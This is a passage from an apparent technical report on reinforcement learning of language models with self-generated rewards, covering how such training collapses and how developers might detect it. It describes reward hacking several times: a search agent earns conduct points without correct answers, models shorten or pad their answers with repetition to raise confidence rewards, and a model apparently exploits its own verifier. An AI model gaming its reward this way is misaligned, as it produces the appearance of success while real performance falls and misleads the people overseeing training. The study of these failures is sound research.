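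A held-out check would also have needed enough questions to detect the fall. The project's early checks used about 36 per dataset. Six datasets of that size would give 216 questions, and a fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent would then be only about 1.7 standard errors in an unpaired comparison of the two averages. With 500 questions per dataset, the fall would have been clear.

Verma first blamed the length limit, since the responses were running into it, and doubled it. The run collapsed again at step 1,416, only 114 steps later than before. The long responses were a symptom of another problem. The agent had learned to earn the points for conduct without finding the right answer, and a higher limit didn't change that. The held-out score had correctly shown that the agent was getting worse, but not why, and stopping early and restarting with a higher limit would have led to another collapse.

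The fix that held was to change the form of the reward. With $f$ as the overlap with the trusted answer, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the new reward was

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f) \times (\text{points for conduct}).$$

A completely wrong answer now earns none of the points for conduct, and a fully correct one earns about 73 percent of them. Verma adds that this works only if the agent is already right reasonably often. On a task where nearly every answer scores zero, the multiplier stays at zero too, and the agent gets no signal from any part of the reward.

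## Five self-generated rewards tracked until they fail

Verma could repair the search agent's reward because it already included trusted answers. A reward computed entirely from the model's own outputs has none, so tuning is the obvious way to keep a run from failing. He and his colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had learned from text but not yet from instructions, on DAPO with five self-generated rewards. They tuned the settings extensively for each reward separately and tracked how the runs went wrong.

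Three of the rewards are the majority vote, self-certainty and low token entropy. The other two use the probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$ that the model gave to the $n$ tokens it actually wrote:

$$r_{\text{prob}} = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n, \qquad r_{\text{traj}} = \frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n}.$$

The probability reward multiplies the token probabilities, while the trajectory-entropy reward averages their logarithms.

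By default, each step sampled 64 problems and eight answers to each, so one pass through DAPO took about 272 steps. He and colleagues used trusted answers only to track training, not to update the model. They logged label accuracy and, for the vote, reward accuracy on the training problems, and they scored the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. All of these measurements are grounded, but only the exam scores are held out.

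### Why the vote settles on an early answer

He and colleagues prove a theorem about what the vote does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. As in the eight-sample example, the best solution for a fixed vote and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the new probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

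A real update covers only some fraction $s$ of the distance, so $p_{\text{new}}=p+s\,(p^*-p)$.

With $p=0.40$, $\beta=1$ and $s=0.1$, the odds of the majority answer are 0.67 to 1. Multiplying them by $e^\beta \approx 2.72$ gives 1.81 to 1, or $p^*=0.644$. One update moves the model a tenth of the way there, from 40 to 42.4 percent. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability passes 95 percent after a little over 40 updates, whether the answer is right or wrong. Near the end, each update removes about 6.3 percent of the other answers' remaining probability, so $p$ approaches 1 geometrically.

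The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes real progress. To check these assumptions, He and colleagues trained the model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem started with between 6.6 and 15.1 percent of the samples. It never lost the lead, and by step 50 it had between 98.5 and 99.8 percent.

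A vote of 1,024 samples is very steady, but the main runs used eight, and with eight a close vote can go either way. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated a question with ten options, two of them nearly tied for the lead. The runner-up won in 30 percent of the runs, and in most runs the lead last changed long before either answer took over. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and kept some sets going for 300 steps. In those sets, none of the 1,792 questions on which one answer had reached 95 percent ever switched to another. The theorem's "initial majority" is therefore best read as the answer that leads after a short early period in which the lead can change.

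More samples would help the answer that was most common at first stay in the lead, but they can't make it correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, a majority vote over 64 samples is wrong at least 99.4 percent of the time.

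### What a one-question theorem leaves out

If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, accuracy on the training problems would move from that of a single answer to that of the initial vote, then stay there. This explains the early gains well. On one set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.2 percent with a vote over two samples and 50.8 percent with a vote over 1,024, so making each answer agree with the larger vote would be a big improvement.

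But in the same comparison, the vote-trained model averaged 68.1 percent with single answers, well above the accuracy the starting model could reach by voting. Training on some questions must have improved the answers to others, an effect the theorem can't describe because it covers only one question. The theorem also doesn't predict a collapse, because the initial vote is right on many problems, and if its majorities never changed, the model would keep answering those correctly.

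So in a collapse, some majority answers that were right must become wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which label accuracy kept falling before performance dropped sharply. Masking the wrong pseudo-labels stabilised the run. Identifying those labels requires the answer key, so masking can help diagnose the problem but isn't a practical remedy.

Stable labels do not guarantee safety. In one deliberately extreme run, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates from those same answers. The vote reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three exams fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had found that fixed pseudo-labels stabilised training, but their model kept generating new answers as it trained, while He and colleagues reused the old ones.

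The theorem also assumes a KL penalty, but the default runs had none. Without one, the optimal solution at each step puts all the probability on the voted answer at once, and only the size and number of updates limit how far the model moves toward it.

### From twenty steps to a thousand

On all three exams in the main comparison, the vote-trained model at first matched or beat a copy trained on trusted answers. Then the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and the exam scores fell. To see whether the decline depended on tuning, He and colleagues varied four settings: the sampling temperature (how random each answer is), the number of updates per batch of answers, the number of samples per problem and the KL penalty. The table gives the vote results that were reported with a step count.

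| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| 64 updates from each batch of answers, instead of one | collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 samples per problem | collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 samples per problem | collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 samples or fewer | stable for the whole pass, about 272 steps |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | collapse postponed by about 40 steps |
| all the stabilising choices together | collapse around step 1,000 |

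Taking more samples made the failure happen sooner. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote pushes the model more strongly and consistently towards the majority answer. Making many updates from one batch is even worse, because the later updates reward answers that the current model might no longer write.

They conclude that the model's starting beliefs, not engineering choices, determine when collapse comes. That is hard to reconcile with a range of 20 to 1,000 steps for a single model. The claim better describes the order in which different models collapse, which they found fairly stable across settings and used as the basis for a forecasting measure, the Model Collapse Step.

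The paper also overstates a little when it calls the collapse "inevitable". Nearly all settings ended in decline, but self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse, and self-certainty stayed stable at every number of samples tried, though it hardly improved the model in those runs. A later method is a stronger exception. *Don't Peek at the Answer* trained the same base model without labels, using outcome-masked GRPO. The model's score rose from 53.0 to 64.4 percent and was still 63.7 percent at the final checkpoint. One stable run doesn't show that a longer one would stay stable, but it suggests that collapse depends on the particular reward and update rule.

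The comparison runs in that paper used scores from a second model, which grades reasoning steps, as the reward, and all of them collapsed within 30 to 40 training steps. In one run, accuracy rose from 53.1 percent at the start to 55.2 percent at step 20, then fell to zero by about step 40. A developer checking every 50 steps would have measured 53 percent at the start and zero at the next check, too late to stop the run before it collapsed.

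### Slow decline, very short answers and repetition

All five rewards favour confidence, but a model can become confident in several ways that have nothing to do with mathematics. Under the probability reward, the answers became very short, because shortening them is the easiest way to raise the reward. It multiplies the token probabilities together, so each additional token with a probability below 1 lowers it. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer earns 0.35 and a hundred-token answer earns 0.00003.

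The two entropy rewards are averages, so they don't penalize length alone, and the model learned to repeat itself. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.4. If the model then adds 600 tokens of repeated text, each almost perfectly predictable from what came before, the average falls to 0.1 and the reward goes up, even though the mathematics in the first 200 tokens hasn't changed.

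The vote and self-certainty declined more slowly. Neither collapsed within one pass, and both kept higher exam scores and label accuracy than the other three. The vote depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward any particular length or wording. He et al. think self-certainty is gentler because it measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution at each position, and does not directly maximise the probability of what the model wrote.

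Response length is easy to measure and would have revealed the very short answers. But a check for short answers would miss padding, just as a check for repetition would miss terse guesses. Held-out accuracy detects both without anyone having to predict how the model will exploit the reward. The slow decline is harder to detect this way because a loss of a point or two between checks is about the size of the sampling error.

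### Thirty-two problems, or five hundred and twelve

The size of the training set made the clearest difference. He and colleagues drew random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, and trained on each for 600 steps of 32 problems, with the vote as the reward. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose as true accuracy fell. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed, while the 512-problem runs always did.

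Because the number of steps was the same, the model repeated the problems in smaller sets many more times. It remained stable when it saw each of 32 problems 600 times, but not when it saw each of 16,384 problems about once. In a separate comparison of four datasets, the runs on 40,000 and 56,000 problems also failed, while those on 8,000 and 17,000 were still steady or improving. But each of those runs lasted one pass, so the larger sets also had several times as many updates, and the comparison can't show whether the failures came from dataset size or the number of updates.

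He et al. explain the result by *localised overfitting*, in which a model trained on few problems learns isolated facts about them without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. A factor of two seems small for the difference between a healthy model and a broken one, and it would leave little room to set an alarm threshold. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) offers a fuller theory, in which a direction shared by all the problems has longer to grow when there are more of them.

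The safe size lies somewhere between 128 and 512 for this model, these problems and 600 steps, and may not apply to other runs. Training directly on a small exam can therefore be fairly safe. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers, scores rose and then held steady on both that exam and AIME 2024, which was not part of the training.

### Every label wrong, and better scores elsewhere

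A badly placed alarm would also do damage in the small runs. He and colleagues looked for DAPO problems that the starting model got wrong with fairly high confidence. They sampled 64 answers to each problem and kept 32 problems on which a wrong answer won with more than 40 percent of the votes. They then trained the model on those 32 problems, using the vote as the reward.

In the first steps, one or two of the pseudo-labels happened to be right, because the training vote used only eight samples. After about 100 steps, label accuracy stayed at zero while the vote reward was converging. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up.

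If a developer had bought trusted answers to exactly these 32 problems and used them as an alarm, every grounded measurement would have triggered it. Label accuracy was zero and the samples were nearly unanimous, so true accuracy on the 32 problems was close to zero, the gap was close to 1, and reward accuracy was close to zero. The developer would have stopped a run that was improving the model's mathematics in general. A check on the two exams would correctly have raised no alarm.

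Whether the alarm is wrong depends on the purpose of the run. If the goal is to answer the 32 training questions, the run has failed completely, and the alarm based on those questions is the one to trust.

It's less clear why the scores went up, but a smaller experiment by He et al. offers some evidence. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable cases, since both had also turned right when the model trained on them directly. In an earlier, larger experiment with 25 problems trained one at a time, only three changed between right and wrong.

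Another possible explanation, from Wilson and colleagues, is that unrelated errors cancel across a batch, but it fits this run poorly. They estimate that cancelling takes hold for Qwen3-4B-Base at roughly 37 to 50 problems per batch, and He and colleagues used 32. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when the same problems return until their errors accumulate, and here all 32 returned at every step. A more ordinary explanation may be enough. Part of the early gain in such runs seems to come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which a model can practise on problems it gets wrong. Qwen models are also known to improve under rewards unrelated to correctness. He and colleagues ran this test on one Qwen model, so the gain might not appear elsewhere.

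### A reward of 1 in a healthy run

With 32 ordinary problems from DAPO, the vote reward climbed quickly towards 1 while the true reward on the same problems stayed high. The model had settled on an answer to each problem, so training had little left to change. An alarm based on near-unanimous votes or on the entropy of the model's answers would have fired here. Both measures are computed on the training problems without trusted answers, so they can't distinguish a model that has settled from one that has collapsed.

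Adding trusted answers for the training problems helps only if one reads them properly. Suppose the vote is right on 24 of the 32 problems. These are invented figures for a run that follows the sharpening theorem exactly:

| | Mean reward | True accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| End | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Accuracy has risen by 15 points and the gap has more than doubled. In the theorem's limit, the gap on the training problems equals the share of problems on which the vote was wrong, no matter how well the run is going. An alarm triggered by a widening gap would stop this run while accuracy was still rising, but one triggered by a drop in accuracy would let it finish.

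Wilson and colleagues measured the start of such a pattern in a real run. Over 20 steps of vote training, the gap on the training problems grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in a matching run on trusted answers it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Single-answer accuracy on MATH-500, which was not used for training, rose by 23.7 points in the vote-trained run.

"Without harm" refers to averages, however. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked each problem separately as models trained on the test problems themselves. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on MATH-500, its average accuracy held steady or rose slightly, but 53.8 percent of the problems lost accuracy and only 0.2 percent went from unsolved to solved. Gains on problems the model could already mostly solve offset the losses in the average. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, lost accuracy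 on 0.8 percent of the same problems. An alarm on average accuracy would not have gone off for either model. Detecting the difference between them requires keeping the result for each problem and counting how many improved and how many got worse, as McNemar's test does.

### A dip at step 200 that recovered

In the third awkward case, which uses a different kind of reward, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and kept another 1,000 for validation. A Countdown player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then received a second prompt telling it to verify the expression step by step, and its verdict became the reward. He and colleagues class this reward as external because checking a solution takes only a few sums, which is much easier than searching for one. But the verdict comes from the model,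 so the reward is self-generated by the definition used here. A short program supplied the grounded check.

Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped, which He and colleagues interpreted as the model trying to exploit its own verifier. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true reward rose throughout, and validation accuracy ended well above that of a model trained on trajectory entropy.

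Reward accuracy can fall while a model gets better because it counts the verifier's mistakes, and the verifier may get worse at the same time as the solver improves. With invented numbers for 100 expressions:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | True accuracy | Reward accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dip | 15 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
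| During the dip | 30 | 5 | 45 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The model solves more puzzles than before, but it also accepts many more wrong expressions. It accepts 86 percent of right expressions and 69 percent of wrong ones, so the reward still favours right expressions, but less than before. An alarm on reward accuracy for the training puzzles would have fired around step 200, and in this example an alarm on the gap would have fired too. An alarm on true accuracy would not have fired for either the training puzzles or the 1,000 validation puzzles.

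At step 200, nobody could have known that the dip would pass. He and colleagues tried two wordings of the verification prompt, and the base model learned with only one of them. An instruction-tuned version of the same model learned with both, with accuracy starting above 60 percent and passing 80. A fall in reward accuracy is therefore a good reason to test held-out accuracy more often, but not to stop training while held-out accuracy is still rising. With one answer to each of 1,000 puzzles, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so a drop large enough to matter would show up at the next check.

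## Forecasting the collapse without labels

In the Countdown run, the drop in reward accuracy was a useful hint, but computing it required a trusted check of every expression. A training run also produces measurements that need no answer key, such as how spread out the model's predictions are, how far it has moved from the starting model, how long its answers are, and how often it gives the same answer to different problems. If one of these reliably changed before accuracy fell, developers could do without trusted answers or save them for when they matter most. A good warning sign has to change early enough for developers to act and stay steady in healthy runs.

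### Entropy, length, KL divergence and repeated answers

Entropy is the obvious candidate for forecasting the collapse without labels, because self-generated rewards favour confidence. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, using four confidence-based rewards. They trained another copy on real test cases.

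| | Near the start | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

By step 100 the two kinds of run look completely different, but it's less clear what an alarm would have done earlier. With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on new programming problems peaked at 16.6 percent at step 30, above the 15.4 percent that training on test cases reached at step 100. Jin and colleagues link such early gains, too, to the model's growing confidence in shorter answers, so an alarm on falling entropy or length could go off while the model is still improving.

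When an alarm comes late, the model can be harder to repair. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from the self-certainty run and trained them on test cases for 40 more steps. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1 percent, about the same as training on test cases from scratch, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0 percent. The damage was smaller with the token-entropy reward, where the two checkpoints reached 15.1 and 14.8 percent.

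Entropy is also a poor guide when comparing models or tasks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relation between entropy and accuracy depends heavily on the task. He et al. found that base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned models from the same families but collapsed sooner. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models throughout training but generalised worse.

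Answer length can move in either direction. In the mathematics runs of He and colleagues, the two entropy rewards led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. In the code runs, the same rewards cut answers to about a seventh of their original length or less. The starting models may explain the difference, since the one in the code runs had learned to write long chains of reasoning, so its answers could shrink a lot. Shorter answers can also be a good sign. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, rewarding brevity alone gave Qwen3-8B its large gain.

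The evidence for KL divergence as a forecast is even weaker. KL divergence jumped in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, but only as accuracy began to fall. In the data-size experiment, it differed by only a factor of two between a healthy run and a failing one.

Counting how often the model gives the same final answer to different problems comes closest to measuring the failure itself. If a model starts answering 1 to everything, the most common answer's share of each batch climbs towards 100 percent. The share does not rise this way when a model settles on a separate answer to each problem. The count takes almost no compute and is worth logging, but it detects only collapse onto a single shared answer.

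### Signs that came early

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes an earlier sign of collapse, the flip rate, or the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rose early in training, then fell as the votes settled, before accuracy visibly dropped. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 percent of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3 percent after it fell.

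But the flip rate also falls when votes settle on correct answers. The proposed method tracks which problems ever had a contested vote, but this doesn't show whether the right answer won. The method therefore shrinks some rewards and skips some updates without stopping the run. Compared with ordinary vote training, average accuracy over four tests rose from 24.1 to 29.2 percent for the Llama model and from 57.6 to 59.7 percent for Qwen3-4B. Measuring flips also requires voting on the same problems repeatedly. In a single pass through a large dataset, each problem comes up only once, so a developer would have to set aside a fixed group of problems for repeated voting, but wouldn't need their answers.

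The longest measured warnings come from agents, which are models that act over many turns. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned part of their reward for making predictions. The researchers set an alarm's thresholds using four collapsed runs and did not change them afterward. The alarm required that entropy had declined, the prediction score had reached 0.95 and length had reached 95 percent of its limit. It went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before three further collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

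Requiring all the conditions at once is a sensible way to combine signs that are unreliable separately. But with only three collapses, all caught, and one false alarm in eleven, we can be 95 percent confident only that the detection rate is above 37 percent, and likewise that the false-alarm rate is below 36 percent. The same researchers had also predicted in advance that weaker models would collapse earlier. The model with 1.7 billion parameters did collapse first, at step 30, but the 8-billion model collapsed at step 65, before the 4-billion model at step 85.

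*What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's book describing the failed search agent, reports a simpler sign. About fifteen steps before the reward collapsed, the number of turns per episode jumped. As a rule of thumb, Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number, and advises saving a checkpoint immediately and lowering the learning rate. This sign predicts a fall in the reward, but a self-generated reward may stay high throughout a collapse. The jump and the collapse could also both fall between two held-out checks 50 steps apart. Such a sign is probably best used to trigger an immediate held-out check, so that a false alarm leads to one extra test instead of ending the run.

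### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues define the *Model Collapse Step* as the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 percent under the majority-vote reward. They propose it as a way to choose among models, not as an alarm. A cheap vote-trained run should predict how much a model would gain from training on trusted answers, so a developer can compare several models before paying for the full training.

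They tested it on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, comparing each model's collapse step with its gain on AIME 2024 after one training pass through DAPO with trusted answers. Models that collapsed later gained more. The researchers call the correlation strong and show it in a plot of the seven models. They also found that the collapse step predicted the gain at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right and the chance that a single answer is.

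To get results faster, He and colleagues sped up the collapse by making many small updates from each batch of answers. The seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The measure clearly separates the three that failed almost at once from the four that lasted over 100 steps. How well it ranks models within either group is much less certain, although they found the order fairly stable when they changed the settings.

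They estimate the cost in generated tokens, allowing 7,000 tokens per response and eight responses per problem:

$$\text{training on trusted answers: } 7{,}000 \times 8 \times 17{,}000 \times 7 \approx 6.66 \text{ billion},$$

$$\text{Model Collapse Step: } 7{,}000 \times 8 \times 32 \times 662 \approx 1.19 \text{ billion}.$$

Here 17,000 is the number of problems, 7 is the number of models, 32 is the number of problems per step, and 662 is the sum of the seven collapse steps. The trial uses 5.6 times fewer tokens. However, the paper's default is 64 problems per step, and if these runs used it, the trial took 2.37 billion tokens and the saving is a factor of 2.8.

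### Does it need trusted answers?

He et al. list the measure as requiring no trusted answers, but their appendix defines reward accuracy by comparing every sample's vote reward with the trusted answer. The trial therefore needs trusted answers to find the step at which training collapsed, though not for the training itself.

The longest of the seven trials ran for 195 steps at 32 problems per step, or 6,240 problems in total, and measuring reward accuracy as defined requires a trusted answer to each. All seven models can share the same set. A developer would still need some labels, but could probably manage with far fewer, because votes on 100 labelled problems would clearly show a fall to nearly zero.

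The 1 percent threshold also puts the collapse step very late. When a pseudo-label is right, every sample for that problem gets the right reward. Reward accuracy can therefore fall below 1 percent only if the vote is wrong on more than 99 percent of problems and hardly any samples differ from the majority answer. Some runs might never reach the threshold. If a model answers 1 to every problem and 1 is the true answer to 2 percent of them, reward accuracy stays at 2 percent.

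A version that needs no labels at all seems possible. In the healthy run on 32 problems, the vote reward rose to 1 because the model had seen the same problems many times. In a first pass through a large dataset, every problem is new, so near-unanimous votes are more suspicious. He and colleagues found that the vote reward reached 1 by step 180 in a base and an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 in two models that were more stable. One could record the step at which the vote reward passes 0.99, but they did not test whether that step predicts the gains from labelled training.

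Some related evidence suggests that a quick rise in reward is a bad sign. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports results for models trained on eight problems with trusted answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1 percent of its highest reward at step 55 and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to get that close and gained 29.7 points.

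### A race between separate answers and a shared one

The Model Collapse Step requires a trial run, but a model that Ding published in October 2026 is meant to predict collapse before any vote training. It also gives a possible explanation for why vote training was safe on 128 problems and failed on 512.

Ding gives each of $N$ problems only two possible answers, + and −. The logit $z_i$ is the logarithm of the odds of + on problem $i$, so the probability of + is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. All the problems share one parameter:

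$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, with a strength set by $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could stand for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

With a vote over three samples, the average push on a problem's logit is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is zero at $p = 1/2$, where the vote is equally likely to go either way. It grows as the model starts to prefer one answer and peaks at $F^* = 1/(6\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.096$, where $z^* \approx 1.32$ and the preferred answer has a probability of about 79 percent. After that it shrinks, because the samples nearly always agree and there is little left to change.

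Suppose the logit is $+a$ on half the problems and $-a$ on the other half, so their pushes on $v$ cancel. If $v$ then shifts slightly towards + by chance, the logits grow in size on the + problems and shrink on the − problems. As long as they are all below the peak, the + problems now push harder than the − problems, and $v$ moves further towards +. Above the peak, the − problems push harder and the shift dies away.

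Whether the model collapses depends on how long the problems stay below the peak. Each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle. The shared parameter gets a contribution at every step, however many problems there are. With $\eta$ as the step size and $w$ as the shared shift in the logits,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w.$$

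$F'$ is the slope of $F$. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating up to the peak shows that the shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with $\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln[F^*/F(a)]$. If the first nudge has size $\delta$, the shift can flip the problems on the losing side once $\delta e^{\Lambda}$ is about 1. This gives the critical number of problems:

$$N_c = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

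Take $a = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The preferred answer has a probability of 0.622, so $F(a) = 0.622 \times 0.378 \times 0.245 \approx 0.0576$. The ratio $F^*/F(a)$ is about 1.67 and its logarithm 0.514, so

$$N_c = \frac{4.605}{0.04 \times 0.514} \approx 224.$$

Halving $\lambda$ raises the threshold to about 896 problems. Making the nudge ten times smaller raises it only to 336.

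### What the simulations confirmed

The formula only approximates the threshold. For the same example, solving the equations numerically without noise gives a threshold of about 175 problems. When Ding simulated the training with random samples, so that the noise supplied the nudge, the threshold was about 100.

The formula does better at predicting how the threshold changes. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60, roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{-2.2}$. Ding had expected an exponent of −2 with a small correction, because the nudge also depends on $\lambda$. When all problems started above the peak, none flipped, even in runs ten times as long. The threshold also depended heavily on the optimiser. With Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, it was 899 problems at $\lambda = 0.2$.

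Near the threshold, even a perfect theory could not predict whether an individual run would collapse. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold was about 536 problems. At 584 problems, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not. Random sampling determined the outcome within roughly the first 100 of 300 passes through the data.

### Forecasts for a small Transformer

A real network has no single $\lambda$, but Ding estimates an equivalent without labels, from the gradients for individual problems. One number measures how far an update on one problem pushes the model towards the same answer on all the others. Another measures how far the update raises the model's confidence in its current top answer to each of the others. This second effect makes the answers to all the problems settle sooner, and if it is strong enough, the theory predicts no collapse however many problems there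 are.

Ding tested this on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. It read six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the networks briefly on trusted answers, until they were right 82 to 92 percent of the time, and then trained them on the vote. One version processed each input twice, the second time with its halves swapped, and used the difference between the two outputs. Taking the difference cancels any push that is the same for every input. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared push back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least in this network.

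The forecasts were less successful. Ding ran the simple model using measurements taken from each network before vote training, and compared its predictions with 924 real runs. In pairs of one run that collapsed and one that did not, the model gave the collapsed run the higher chance of collapse about 87 percent of the time. But it underestimated how often runs collapsed, predicting a 46 percent chance on average when 71 percent of them did.

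Ding also grouped the runs by their settings, six to a group, and checked whether each forecast fell on the correct side of 50 percent. The forecasts did so for 71 percent of the 154 groups, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73 percent. Nearly all the errors were in the dangerous direction. Forty-three groups collapsed after a forecast of stability, and one stayed stable after a forecast of collapse.

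Much of the forecast's success in ranking came from identifying the networks with no shared push. Among the ordinary networks, the forecast was right for 67 percent of groups, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 81 percent. For one of these networks, the theory predicted essentially no growth in the shared shift, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Training also changes the values used to make the forecast. In one of the modified networks, the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass. Ding did not test pretrained language models. For now, such a forecast might help to compare designs, but a low predicted risk does not justify skipping held-out checks.

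### Rewarding different answers

If a model collapses by giving every problem the same answer, one can try rewarding variety. Ding added a bonus of $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + across a batch of problems and $H$ is its entropy. The bonus is largest when the batch is evenly split between + and −. According to the theory, any $\beta$ above 1/2 stops the shared shift. The bonus worked in the simple model, where accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

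In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs without the bonus ended with most problems getting the same answer. With $\beta$ at 0.5 or more, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave a balanced mix of confident answers unrelated to the task, and no simple feature of the input matched them more than 58 percent of the time. Ding explains that a network has several directions that move many problems at once. Some push half the problems towards + and half towards −, which the bonus does not penalise. Once the bonus blocked the strongest direction, another took over.

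This outcome is harder to detect than the original one, because the number of identical answers across problems would look normal and the high confidence would resemble that of a healthy run that had converged. A check against trusted answers would still show accuracy at chance.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a reward bonus for answers that are rare among the samples for the same problem. They count a problem as collapsed when one answer, right or wrong, makes up at least 95 percent of the samples. For $G$ samples per problem, they calculate that preventing collapse requires a bonus weight above $1/\ln(G-1)$, or about 0.37 for 16 samples. This threshold applies if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If it is added afterwards, the weight needs to be two to three times as large.

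On MATH-500, the bonus prevented this kind of collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. It also lowered the accuracy of single answers, because the model no longer concentrated on its majority answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change how they rank in popularity, so it can keep a correct answer among the samples but cannot make that answer win the vote.

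## Tracking calibration during training

Entropy and the other label-free signs measure how confident a model has become, but not whether its confident answers are right. Developers can measure that directly with a small labelled set. A model is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Self-generated rewards push confidence up, so a loss of calibration may be a warning sign, but calibration can also get worse while a model is improving.

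### Three measures on eight problems

Let $q_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer to problem $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two of the common measures are simple averages over $N$ problems:

$$\text{mean over-confidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - c_i), \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - c_i)^2.$$

The third, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the problems into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares each group's average confidence $q(B_m)$ with its accuracy $a(B_m)$:

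$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|a(B_m) - q(B_m)\big|.$$

Here are eight invented problems at two checkpoints of a vote-trained run, with ten samples per problem. Confidence is the vote share of the most common answer.

| Problem | Early: vote share | Early: majority answer | Early: correct samples | Late: vote share | Late: majority answer | Late: correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
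| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.9 | 1.0 | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.9 | 1.0 | right | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | right | 0.7 | 1.0 | right | 1.0 |
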